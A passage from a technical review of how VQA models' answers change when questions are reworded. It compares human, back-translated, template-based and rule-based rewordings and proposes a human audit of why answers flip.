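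The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Many of the faulty rewordings must still have contained enough of the question to answer it, because after training that included back-translated questions, BUTD scored 65.16% on the originals and 63.18% on the rewordings, a gap of only 2 points. The model therefore probably didn't score zero on the faulty rewordings before that training, which would have lowered its accuracy by 0.16 × 63.32, or 10.1 points, more than the whole fall. The training also cut the flip rate to 18.8%.

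Tang and colleagues' program ranked candidate rewordings by similarity alone, without checking the VQA model's answers. They call the rewordings adversarial, which usually means chosen to make a model fail, but that kind of selection didn't inflate the 36.72%.

Another, cruder method inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps words at random. Training on the edited questions lowered BUTD's accuracy by 0.59 points. Many questions are too short for such edits, and an edit can change the meaning.

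### Questions generated from the answer

Shah and colleagues' question generator works backwards from the answer. It takes the VQA model's scores for all the candidate answers and the image regions the model relied on, adds random noise, and passes the result to a recurrent network trained to reproduce the original question. Changing the noise produces different questions. The generator uses the image regions because an answer like "yes" fits many questions about any picture.

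Many of the generated questions were bad. When Shah and colleagues trained on all of them, accuracy on the VQA v2 validation split fell by 4.5 points for BUTD, 3.3 for Pythia and 1.3 for BAN. They therefore added a filter that kept a question only if the model answered it correctly or its encoding had a similarity above 0.9 to the original's. With the filter, all three models did slightly better than without generated questions.

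Kant and colleagues ran the same generator with 88 different noise inputs per question. They applied its filter, required an SBERT similarity of at least 0.85, and kept up to three rewordings of each question. Even with this lower cutoff, an average of only 0.96 rewordings per question remained, and they judged these worse than the back-translations.

The filter would also be a poor choice for building a test. It keeps some questions because the model answers them correctly, so the model would look less sensitive to wording than it is.

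### VQA P2

*Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering* introduced VQA P2, a set of 36,175 questions that a program made by replacing words in VQA v2 validation questions. It has three kinds of replacement:

| Kind | Examples | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "refrigerator" → "fridge", "car" → "automobile" | Same |
| Paraphrase | "participating in" → "taking part in" | Same |
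| Antonym | "open" → "closed", "full" → "empty" | Opposite |

Only the synonyms and paraphrases are rewordings in the sense of VQA-Rephrasings. The antonyms test whether a model notices that the question has changed.

The synonym and paraphrase rules come from the Paraphrase Database, a collection of over 100 million paraphrases that programs extracted from human-written text. The antonyms come from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. The developers dropped rules that matched no VQA question or used words outside the VQA vocabulary. They also dropped synonym and paraphrase rules with low confidence scores.

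They applied antonyms only to yes-or-no questions that began with phrases such as "Is the" or "Are these". Replacing "open" with its antonym reverses the answer to "Is the window open?", but in "What's near the open window?" the adjective only helps to identify the window. A program also checked that the word had the right sense in the question.

All of these checks are automatic, and the developers report no human check of the finished questions. They rely on earlier evidence that the database's scores agree well with human judgement.

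Machine-made rewordings can introduce errors in at least two ways. The developers accepted a synonym or paraphrase even if the original phrase only entailed it, so a rule could replace a word with a more general one. Replacing "cars" with "vehicles" in a counting question could change the answer. Some opposites also don't cover every case. A half-full glass, for example, is neither full nor empty.

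The developers measured VQA accuracy before and after the replacement and a consensus score for each pair of questions, but they did not report a flip rate. They tested BAN and a transformer without large-scale pretraining, along with two module networks, StackNMN and XNM, which answer a question by choosing a sequence of small operations such as finding an object.

| Model | Synonyms | Paraphrases | Antonyms |
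|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | −1.8 | −0.4 | −12.1 |
| Transformer | −3.2 | −1.7 | −11.2 |
| StackNMN | −2.3 | −0.4 | −10.1 |
| XNM | −2.4 | −1.2 | −10.8 |

BAN's accuracy fell 1.8 points when rules replaced words with synonyms, compared with 9.1 points on human rewordings in the 2019 results. People often rewrite the whole sentence, while the rules change a word or phrase and never introduce an unfamiliar word.

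The developers suggest that paraphrases lowered scores less than synonyms did because paraphrases mostly alter linking phrases, such as "be considered", that models may ignore, while synonyms can replace the name of the object in question. That is plausible, but there seem to be very few paraphrases. The overall scores match the scores for each kind only if roughly four-fifths of the questions are synonyms, a sixth are antonyms and a few per cent are paraphrases. With those shares, antonyms also cause about half of the 3.6-point overall drop for StackNMN and XNM, so a single VQA P2 score is a poor measure of sensitivity to rewording.

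Models can also learn the rules used to make the rewordings. The developers used the VQA P2 rules to alter training questions, then trained the module networks to use the same sequence of operations for a question and its altered version. XNM's pair score on VQA P2 rose from 68.8% to 74.4%, but its consensus score on VQA-Rephrasings rose by only 0.4 points. Learning to handle these substitutions evidently did little to help it with human phrasing.

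### Writing both questions from templates

Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, gained even more control by generating both questions of each pair. They filled in nearly 200 templates with existing human annotations of the objects in each picture, making over 190,000 pairs. The program rewords a question by filling in a different template of the same type. For example, "What color is the bottle on the shelf, white or blue?" becomes "Does the color of the bottle on the shelf seem more white or blue?" The annotations supply the answer, so nobody has to collect ten human answers for each question.

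Most of the six models tested gave consistent answers to only about 60–80% of pairs. Just changing the order of the choices in a question lowered performance by 10–15%. Because the program changes one thing at a time, the cause of such a drop is clear. But templates produce a narrow range of questions, and a model's failure on them may not predict how it handles questions that people write.

Jimenez and colleagues also checked the questions. For each type of question in each test, they took 100 pairs and had five workers answer every question, with "ambiguous" as one of the options. A builder of a set like VQA P2 could do the same at little cost.

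### Rules chosen because a model failed

A year before VQA-Rephrasings, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for rewordings that made a VQA model answer wrongly. The model chose from four given answers and got about 56% of validation questions right. Their program back-translated the questions the model had answered correctly, looked for rewordings that changed the answer, and turned those rewordings into general replacement rules. It discarded rules that changed the meaning too often, then picked the set that caused the most failures with the least overlap, and people vetted the rules in that set.

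| Rule | Example of a changed answer | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | Colour of a jet: gray → white | 3.9% |
| "Who is" → "Who's", "What has" → "What's" | Person holding a baby: woman → man | 3.3% |
| "color" → "colour" | Colour of a tray: pink → green | 2.2% |
| "Where is" → "Where's", "How is" → "How's" | Place of a jet: sky → airport | 2.1% |

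Together, these four rules changed more than 10% of the model's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the first rule's effect to the lack of "Which" questions in the training set. After they retrained the model with questions rewritten by the rules, its error rate on a test made with the same rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, while its ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

The program searched for rules that caused failures and reported the failure rates on the same validation questions, so these rates measure how badly the worst rules it found affect this model rather than the effect of an average rewording. Rules written by 26 people with graduate training in the field turned 3.0% of right answers wrong, compared with 14.2% for the program's rules that the same people accepted.

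Searching separately for each question inflates the rate much more. In another experiment, workers had ten attempts to reword a question that the model had answered correctly, and saw immediately whether the answer changed. About 34% of the time, they produced a rewording that changed the answer and that other people judged equivalent. The program did so 36% of the time. If a model had a 5% chance of failing on any one rewording, and its failures were independent, ten attempts would find at least one failure 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

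The program's search also produced many faulty rules. On average, the 26 experts accepted only 8.69 of the 20 rules they reviewed for the VQA model. One rejected rule changed "are" to "is", which gives "Where is the water bottles".

### Which kind to use

| Source of rewordings | Range of wording | Is it clear what changed? | Faulty rewordings | Chosen because a model failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
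| People (Shah and colleagues) | Wide | No | 1.1% flagged, then rewritten | No |
| Back-translation (Tang and colleagues) | Small edits | Partly | 16% of a sample of 100 | No |
| Question generator (Shah and colleagues) | Little variety | No | Not measured | No, but the filter keeps some that the model got right |
| VQA P2 | A word or phrase | Yes | Not measured | No |
| Searched rules (Ribeiro and colleagues) | A word or phrase | Yes | Experts rejected over half of the rules | Yes |

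The error figures are not directly comparable because the judges followed different instructions and those who checked the human rewordings seem to have been lenient.

Human rewordings are the best choice for estimating how often ordinary differences in phrasing change a model's answers. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, people's rewordings of VQA questions differed from the originals by 18.1 characters on average, compared with 6.2 for machine-made ones. One person reworded "Where is the blue van?" as "What is the blue van's location?", a change of structure that back-translation tends not to make.

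The drawback of that variety, as the VQA P2 paper points out, is that a human rewording may change the vocabulary, structure and length at once, so a changed answer doesn't show which one mattered. The paper also criticizes people's tendency to pad questions with filler phrases. Substitution rules are better for testing one kind of change.

A faster compromise is to let a program propose rewordings and have people check them. The experts took 16.9 minutes on average to write their own rules for the VQA model, and 10.1 minutes to judge the program's. A builder who does this should choose the rewordings before running any model and report the flip rate over all of them. If the program searches for rewordings that make the model fail, the resulting questions are still useful for finding faults to fix, but their flip rate shouldn't appear next to one from rewordings that weren't selected for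 causing failures.

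## Finding out why an answer changed

A flip rate measures how often a model's answers change, but not why. If a model answers a question correctly and then gets its rewording wrong, it may have misread the new phrasing. But the rewording may also ask something slightly different, or the scoring program may have marked a good answer as wrong.

Papers on VQA-Rephrasings mostly attribute changed answers to the model. Jolly and Kapoor, for instance, assume that originals and rewordings "contain the same amount of semantic information". They planned to look into why even extensive pretraining didn't close the gap. The data may be part of the reason.

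### Where the model looked

If a new wording moves a model's attention (the weights it gives to regions of the picture) to the wrong region, the answer may well change.

Shah and colleagues visualized which parts of an image Pythia attended to for several wordings of the same question. In one example, the correct answer was "yellow", but the baseline Pythia model answered "yellow" to two wordings and "blue" to the other two. Its attention missed the relevant regions for some wordings. With cycle-consistent training, its attention covered those regions and it answered "yellow" to all four.

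The team picked these examples to illustrate its method, so they can't show how often attention moves when the answer changes, or how often it moves without the answer changing.

Goel and colleagues did measure attention. They calculated the average distance between a model's attention weights for an original question and for its rewordings. They did the same for yes-or-no versions of the question, such as "Is there 1 sailboat?", and repeated both measurements after their extra training. The distances below are in ten-thousandths:

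| Model | Rewordings, before training | Rewordings, after | Yes-or-no versions, before | Yes-or-no versions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 15.51 | 13.88 | 31.72 | 26.73 |
| BAN | 5.03 | 3.64 | 8.09 | 5.41 |
| Pythia | 5.40 | 3.37 | 11.41 | 5.83 |

Attention moved less for a rewording than for a yes-or-no version. Before the extra training, BUTD's attention moved three times as far as BAN's, yet the two models kept about the same share of their right answers on rewordings (79.21% and 79.93%). This comparison is rough because the models compute attention differently, but it provides no evidence that models with steadier attention give steadier answers.

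The distances are also surprisingly small. If a model's weights add up to 1, moving one percentage point of weight from one region to another gives a distance of 0.014, nine times BUTD's average. Either attention hardly moved, in which case it can't explain many changed answers, or the figures are on some other scale. Goel and colleagues don't say which. It would be more useful to compare the distances for pairs where the answer changed with those for pairs where it didn't.

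To make Pythia's attention more consistent, Shah and colleagues added a training penalty that grew with the distance between its attention for a question and for a generated rewording of it. Accuracy on the VQA v2 validation split fell by 1.34 points, so they dropped the penalty. They suspected that the model had too many training objectives to satisfy at once. Another possible reason is that many of the generated questions were bad, and a model shouldn't attend to the same part of the image for two questions that ask different things. They reported only ordinary accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty made answers more consistent across rewordings.

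A more direct test is possible in a model like BUTD, which uses its summary of the question twice, first to weight the image regions and then to multiply the weighted image features. A tester can run the reworded question with the original question's image weights. If the old answer comes back, the shift in attention caused the change. If it doesn't, the new summary changed the answer in the later step, and the attention map would have been misleading.

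It also helps to record how strongly the model preferred its answer, since a near-tie can flip after any small change. But confidence is a crude guide. When Shah and colleagues used it to predict which of BUTD's answers were right, their F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.74. They don't say whether they scored the detection of right answers or of wrong ones. If they scored right answers, calling every answer right would have done at least as well, since that gives an F1 of 0.79 for a model that is right 65% of the time.

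### How much word order matters

Rewording a question usually changes both its words and their order. In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) changed only the order. They moved the opening of the question to the end ("what color is the flower?" became "the flower what color is?"), shuffled the words at random, or reversed them ("flower the is color what?"). They then counted how many of a model's correct answers on the VQA v2 validation questions stayed correct.

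| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Right answers kept, opening moved to the end | Right answers kept, shuffled | Right answers kept, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no picture | 45.09% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 51.0% |
| SAN | 62.78% | 73.7% | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| BUTD | 65.56% | 79.7% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| BAN | 67.07% | 84.6% | 78.3% | 68.1% |
| LXMERT | 64.51% | 90.4% | 82.6% | 78.6% |
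| MCAN | 68.65% | 91.7% | 82.6% | 80.4% |

SAN is an older attention model, and MCAN is built from transformer layers. All the models given the image kept about two-thirds or more of their correct answers when the question's words were in reverse order. Much of their success therefore depended on which words were present.

BUTD kept 79.7% of its correct answers when the opening of the question moved to the end, as in "the flower what color is?" This is close to the 79.21% that Goel and colleagues measured on human rewordings. The two measures treat partial credit differently and cover different questions, but it is still odd that BUTD loses about the same share of its correct answers on fluent human rewordings. Unfamiliar words may be as hard for the model as a strange order. Some of the human rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning, which moving the opening rarely does.

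BUTD learned to rely on word order, though it could have done nearly as well without it. When Teney and colleagues trained it on questions without word order, it lost only 0.62 points of accuracy. When Peng and colleagues trained it on normal questions and then shuffled the questions at test time, accuracy fell from 65.56% to 49.83%.

A question's opening words also seem to matter a great deal. BUTD's accuracy fell to 37.32% when those words were removed and to 40.78% when it was given only those words. People often rewrite the opening, so it is a sensible place to start when investigating a particular failure.

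A tester can find out why an answer changed by turning the reworded question back into the original one step at a time. Suppose a model counts parking meters correctly when asked "How many parking meters do you see?" but not when asked "What is the quantity of parking meters present?" The tester can replace "quantity" with "number", then "present" with "you see", then return to the original "How many" question, and note which step restores the right answer. Repeating this over many failures would show which kinds of change the model can't handle.

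### Rewordings that ask something else

All of this assumes that the rewording means the same as the original. A simple way to check is to try to imagine a picture for which the two questions have different right answers. Several of the groups that Shah and colleagues published fail:

| Original | Rewording | Where the answers could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a low calorie meal? | Is this meal healthy? | Salmon with avocado and nuts |
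| Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats? | What type of boats are mainly in the harbour? | A harbour full of rowing boats |
| Do the pillows match the bedspread? | Is the pattern on pillows and bedspread similar? | Plain blue pillows on a blue striped bedspread |
| Is this animal dangerous? | Is this animal threatening? | A sleeping lion |
| How high is the plane in the sky? | Do you know the plane's current altitude? | Any picture, if the reader takes the question literally |

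The rewordings in the harbour group stray furthest from the original question's meaning. The original asks whom the harbour serves and offers two choices. One rewording asks which of the two kinds of boat is more numerous, another asks what type of boat is most common without offering choices, and the last asks which kind the harbour would suit better. These questions could have different answers for a fishing harbour with three visiting yachts and one boat at sea.

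The plane question is a different kind of problem. Most people would hear "Do you know the plane's current altitude?" as a polite request for the altitude, and a good model should too. But the writers were told not to turn an open question into a yes-or-no one, as in the utensils example. A model that says "yes" is answering the literal question, so the rewording is at least partly to blame.

A rewording can change a question's meaning without changing the correct answer. If the picture shows a plain green salad, the answer to both questions about the meal is "yes", so the rewording doesn't lower the score. Knowing whether a rewording caused a wrong mark requires looking at the photograph.

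The interface hid the picture from the writers. The checkers in the second stage probably couldn't see it either, since Shah and colleagues mention only the original question and its rewording in describing what the checkers saw. Without a picture, the checkers' rule about differing plausible answers works badly for yes-or-no questions, because "yes" and "no" are plausible answers to almost all of them, so a checker who had never seen the meal had little reason to reject "healthy".

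Showing checkers the photograph would have caused the opposite mistake. Someone looking at the salad might accept "Is this meal healthy?", or even "Is this meal green?", because the answer is the same. It is better to ask checkers twice, first about the wording alone and then with the picture. The first check shows whether the question is a true rewording, and the second shows whether the old answers can still be used to mark it.

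### Questions that were ambiguous to begin with

Sometimes the original question already has more than one meaning. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2022) studied such questions from the VQA v2 training split in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*. They asked workers to group the answers to a question by what each person seemed to think it was asking, then to rewrite the question for each group. In one example, some people had named a species and others a colour.

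An earlier project had labelled the starting questions ambiguous, and the most promising ones came first. Even so, workers judged only 307 of 1,249 to be ambiguous. After clean-up, 241 remained, with 629 rewritten questions between them. The most common sources of confusion were location, kind, and having to choose one of several options. Many of the questions not judged ambiguous had drawn different answers because the picture didn't contain the information and people had to guess.

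The share of ambiguous questions in VQA-Rephrasings is unknown, since this sample came from another split and was chosen to contain ambiguous ones. Such questions can make the score too high or too low.

Suppose six people answered a question with a species and four with a colour. A writer who saw the species as the expected answer would probably reword the question as "What species is this?" A model that answers "purple" has misunderstood the rewording, but it gets full marks because four annotators said "purple". Now suppose all ten people happened to name a species. If a rewording makes the colour reading more natural, a model that answers "purple" scores zero. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that an ambiguous question can still get unanimous answers when few people answer it.

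### Marking against answers to another question

VQA's validation split has ten reference answers for each of its 214,354 original questions, or 2,143,540 in total. The file that Shah and colleagues published has no answers for the rewordings, and nobody answered the rewordings in either stage of the collection. Each rewording therefore depends on the answers people gave to the original wording.

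The harbour question shows how a correct answer can be marked wrong. Suppose six annotators answered the original with "yachts", three with "fishing boats" and one with "both". The photograph shows a few yachts and many small sailing boats. A model answers "yachts" to the original and scores 1. Asked what type of boats are mainly in the harbour, it answers "sailboats", which is correct but scores 0 because no annotator gave that answer. The group's CS(4) is then 0, and the change is recorded as a right answer turning wrong.

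A rewording can also keep a question's meaning but change how people phrase the answer. They might answer "How high is the plane in the sky?" with "very high", but "What altitude is the plane flying at?" with a number of feet. Because the marking requires an exact match, a model that adapts its answer to the phrasing, as a person would, can lose marks.

Automatically grouping similar answers is a possible but risky remedy. Jolly and colleagues used word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together) to merge the annotators' answers, then measured agreement among them on a scale from 0 to 1. On VQA v2, agreement rose from 0.705 to 0.760 with a strict threshold and to 0.907 with a loose one. But in one of their examples, the loose threshold gave perfect agreement even though the annotators had split between "yes" and "no", evidently because it merged the two as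 synonyms.

*Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* reports that, for several models and datasets, a language model's ratings agree better with people's judgements than the usual scores do. The mismatch could still affect these ratings, since the language model may well reject "sailboats" too if it compares that answer with the ten answers to the original harbour question.

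### How much the doubtful rewordings can explain

These problems are probably small. The checkers flagged only 1.1% of the rewordings, and writers replaced those. The examples in a paper don't reliably represent the other 40,000 groups, and many of the doubtful rewordings probably have the same answer as the original question.

Bad rewordings would also have to be very common to explain the whole drop. In Le's run, BUTD scored 62.4% on the originals and 54.7% on the rewordings. If it did as well on sound rewordings as on the originals and scored zero on bad ones, about 12% of the rewordings would have to be bad. A model often gets some credit on a bad rewording by luck, so the share would have to be even higher, more than ten times what the checkers found.

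The model seems to matter too. When Jolly and Kapoor gave BUTD a better question encoder, its drop shrank from 8.9 to 5.3 points on the same rewordings and reference answers, so faulty data probably can't explain much more than 5.3 of the 8.9 points.

Bad rewordings lower every model's score, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the drop. If 5% of the rewordings are bad, they can change the gap between two models by at most about 5 points. That is too little to erase BAN's 9-point lead over MUTAN on the rewordings, but it could erase BAN's 1.7-point lead over Pythia.

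Bad rewordings can distort small differences between models' scores because they don't hurt all models equally. A model that distinguishes "low calorie" from "healthy" may change its answer and lose the mark, while one that treats them as the same keeps its answer and the mark. Bad rewordings may therefore lower scores more as models improve.

Bad rewordings can lower the consensus score much more than average accuracy. If 5% of rewordings are bad and they are spread at random, about 14% of groups contain at least one (1 − 0.95³), and one answer marked wrong is enough to reduce a group's CS(4) to 0.

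### An audit

Measuring how much each cause contributes would take new human answers but no new models. An audit could go as follows.

1. **Draw the changed answers at random.** List every pair in which the model got the original right and a rewording wrong, and sample 400 of them. Mix in 200 pairs in which both answers were right, so that workers can't guess which ones failed.
2. **Collect new answers to the rewordings.** Show ten people the photograph and the reworded question, without the original or its answers.
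3. **Collect new answers to the originals as well**, from ten other people. No two sets of ten people answer alike, and without this step their ordinary differences would look like an effect of the rewording.
4. **Compare the answers.** People should do this, so that "yacht" and "yachts" count as the same answer.

This comes to 12,000 answers, about 1% of what it would take to collect ten for every rewording. For each of the 400 failures, the comparison points to a cause:

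| Do people give the same main answer to both wordings? | Does the model's answer fit the new answers to the rewording? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model |
| Yes | Yes | The marking |
| No | Yes | The rewording |
| No | No | The rewording, and perhaps the model too |

With 400 failures, each share has a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points. That is enough to tell whether faulty rewordings cause a tenth of the failures or a third.

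It would also help to know which part of the picture an answer refers to. *VQA Therapy* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2023) introduced a dataset that marks the image region behind each different answer to a question. If two people answer "yachts" and "sailboats" about the same boats, they disagree about a name, but if they mean boats at opposite ends of the harbour, the wording may have led them to different parts of the picture.

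An auditor could measure how well people do on the whole test by drawing a separate random sample of 1,000 complete groups. A different person would answer each of the four wordings in a group, because someone who answered all four would remember the first answer and repeat it. The auditor would then mark those 4,000 answers against the original ten, as if they came from a model. If people lose 3 points between the originals and the rewordings and a model loses 8, roughly 5 points of the model's loss are due to the model itself.

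The same answers give a human consensus score, which could serve as a rough ceiling. If people matched at least one reference answer 95% of the time on every wording, and their misses were independent, their CS(4) would be 81%. A model scoring 54% would fail almost half the groups but reach two-thirds of the human level. A model could exceed this ceiling, because it can learn to give the most common answer while people sometimes give unusual ones.

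Nobody seems to have published such an audit of VQA-Rephrasings, and Shah and colleagues gave no human scores for the rewordings. Other researchers have done parts of one on other questions. Jimenez and colleagues had five workers answer samples of their template questions, and Tang and colleagues had four people judge 100 back-translated questions.

The ambiguity check in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* is the easiest to reuse. It covered 100 ambiguous questions, each in three versions: the original, one rewritten by a person and one rewritten by a program. Judges saw each version with two answers, one that fitted the intended meaning and one that fitted another reading. They were expected to accept both answers if the question was ambiguous and only the intended one if it was clear. The program's versions were generally less ambiguous than the originals.

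In a rewording test, judges would see the most common human answer to the original question and the model's answer to the rewording. If they reject the human answer for the reworded question, the rewording changed the question, and if they accept the model's answer, it should have counted as correct. This takes much less work than collecting new answers, but people may accept an answer they would never have thought of themselves, so it probably overstates the model's accuracy.

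Whichever method an auditor uses, at least three people should judge each pair. In trials by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, two vetted annotators agreed 79.5% of the time about which questions were ambiguous, and five online workers agreed 73.5% of the time on average. The auditor should also report how often the judges disagreed, because disagreement limits how precisely the failures can be divided among the causes.
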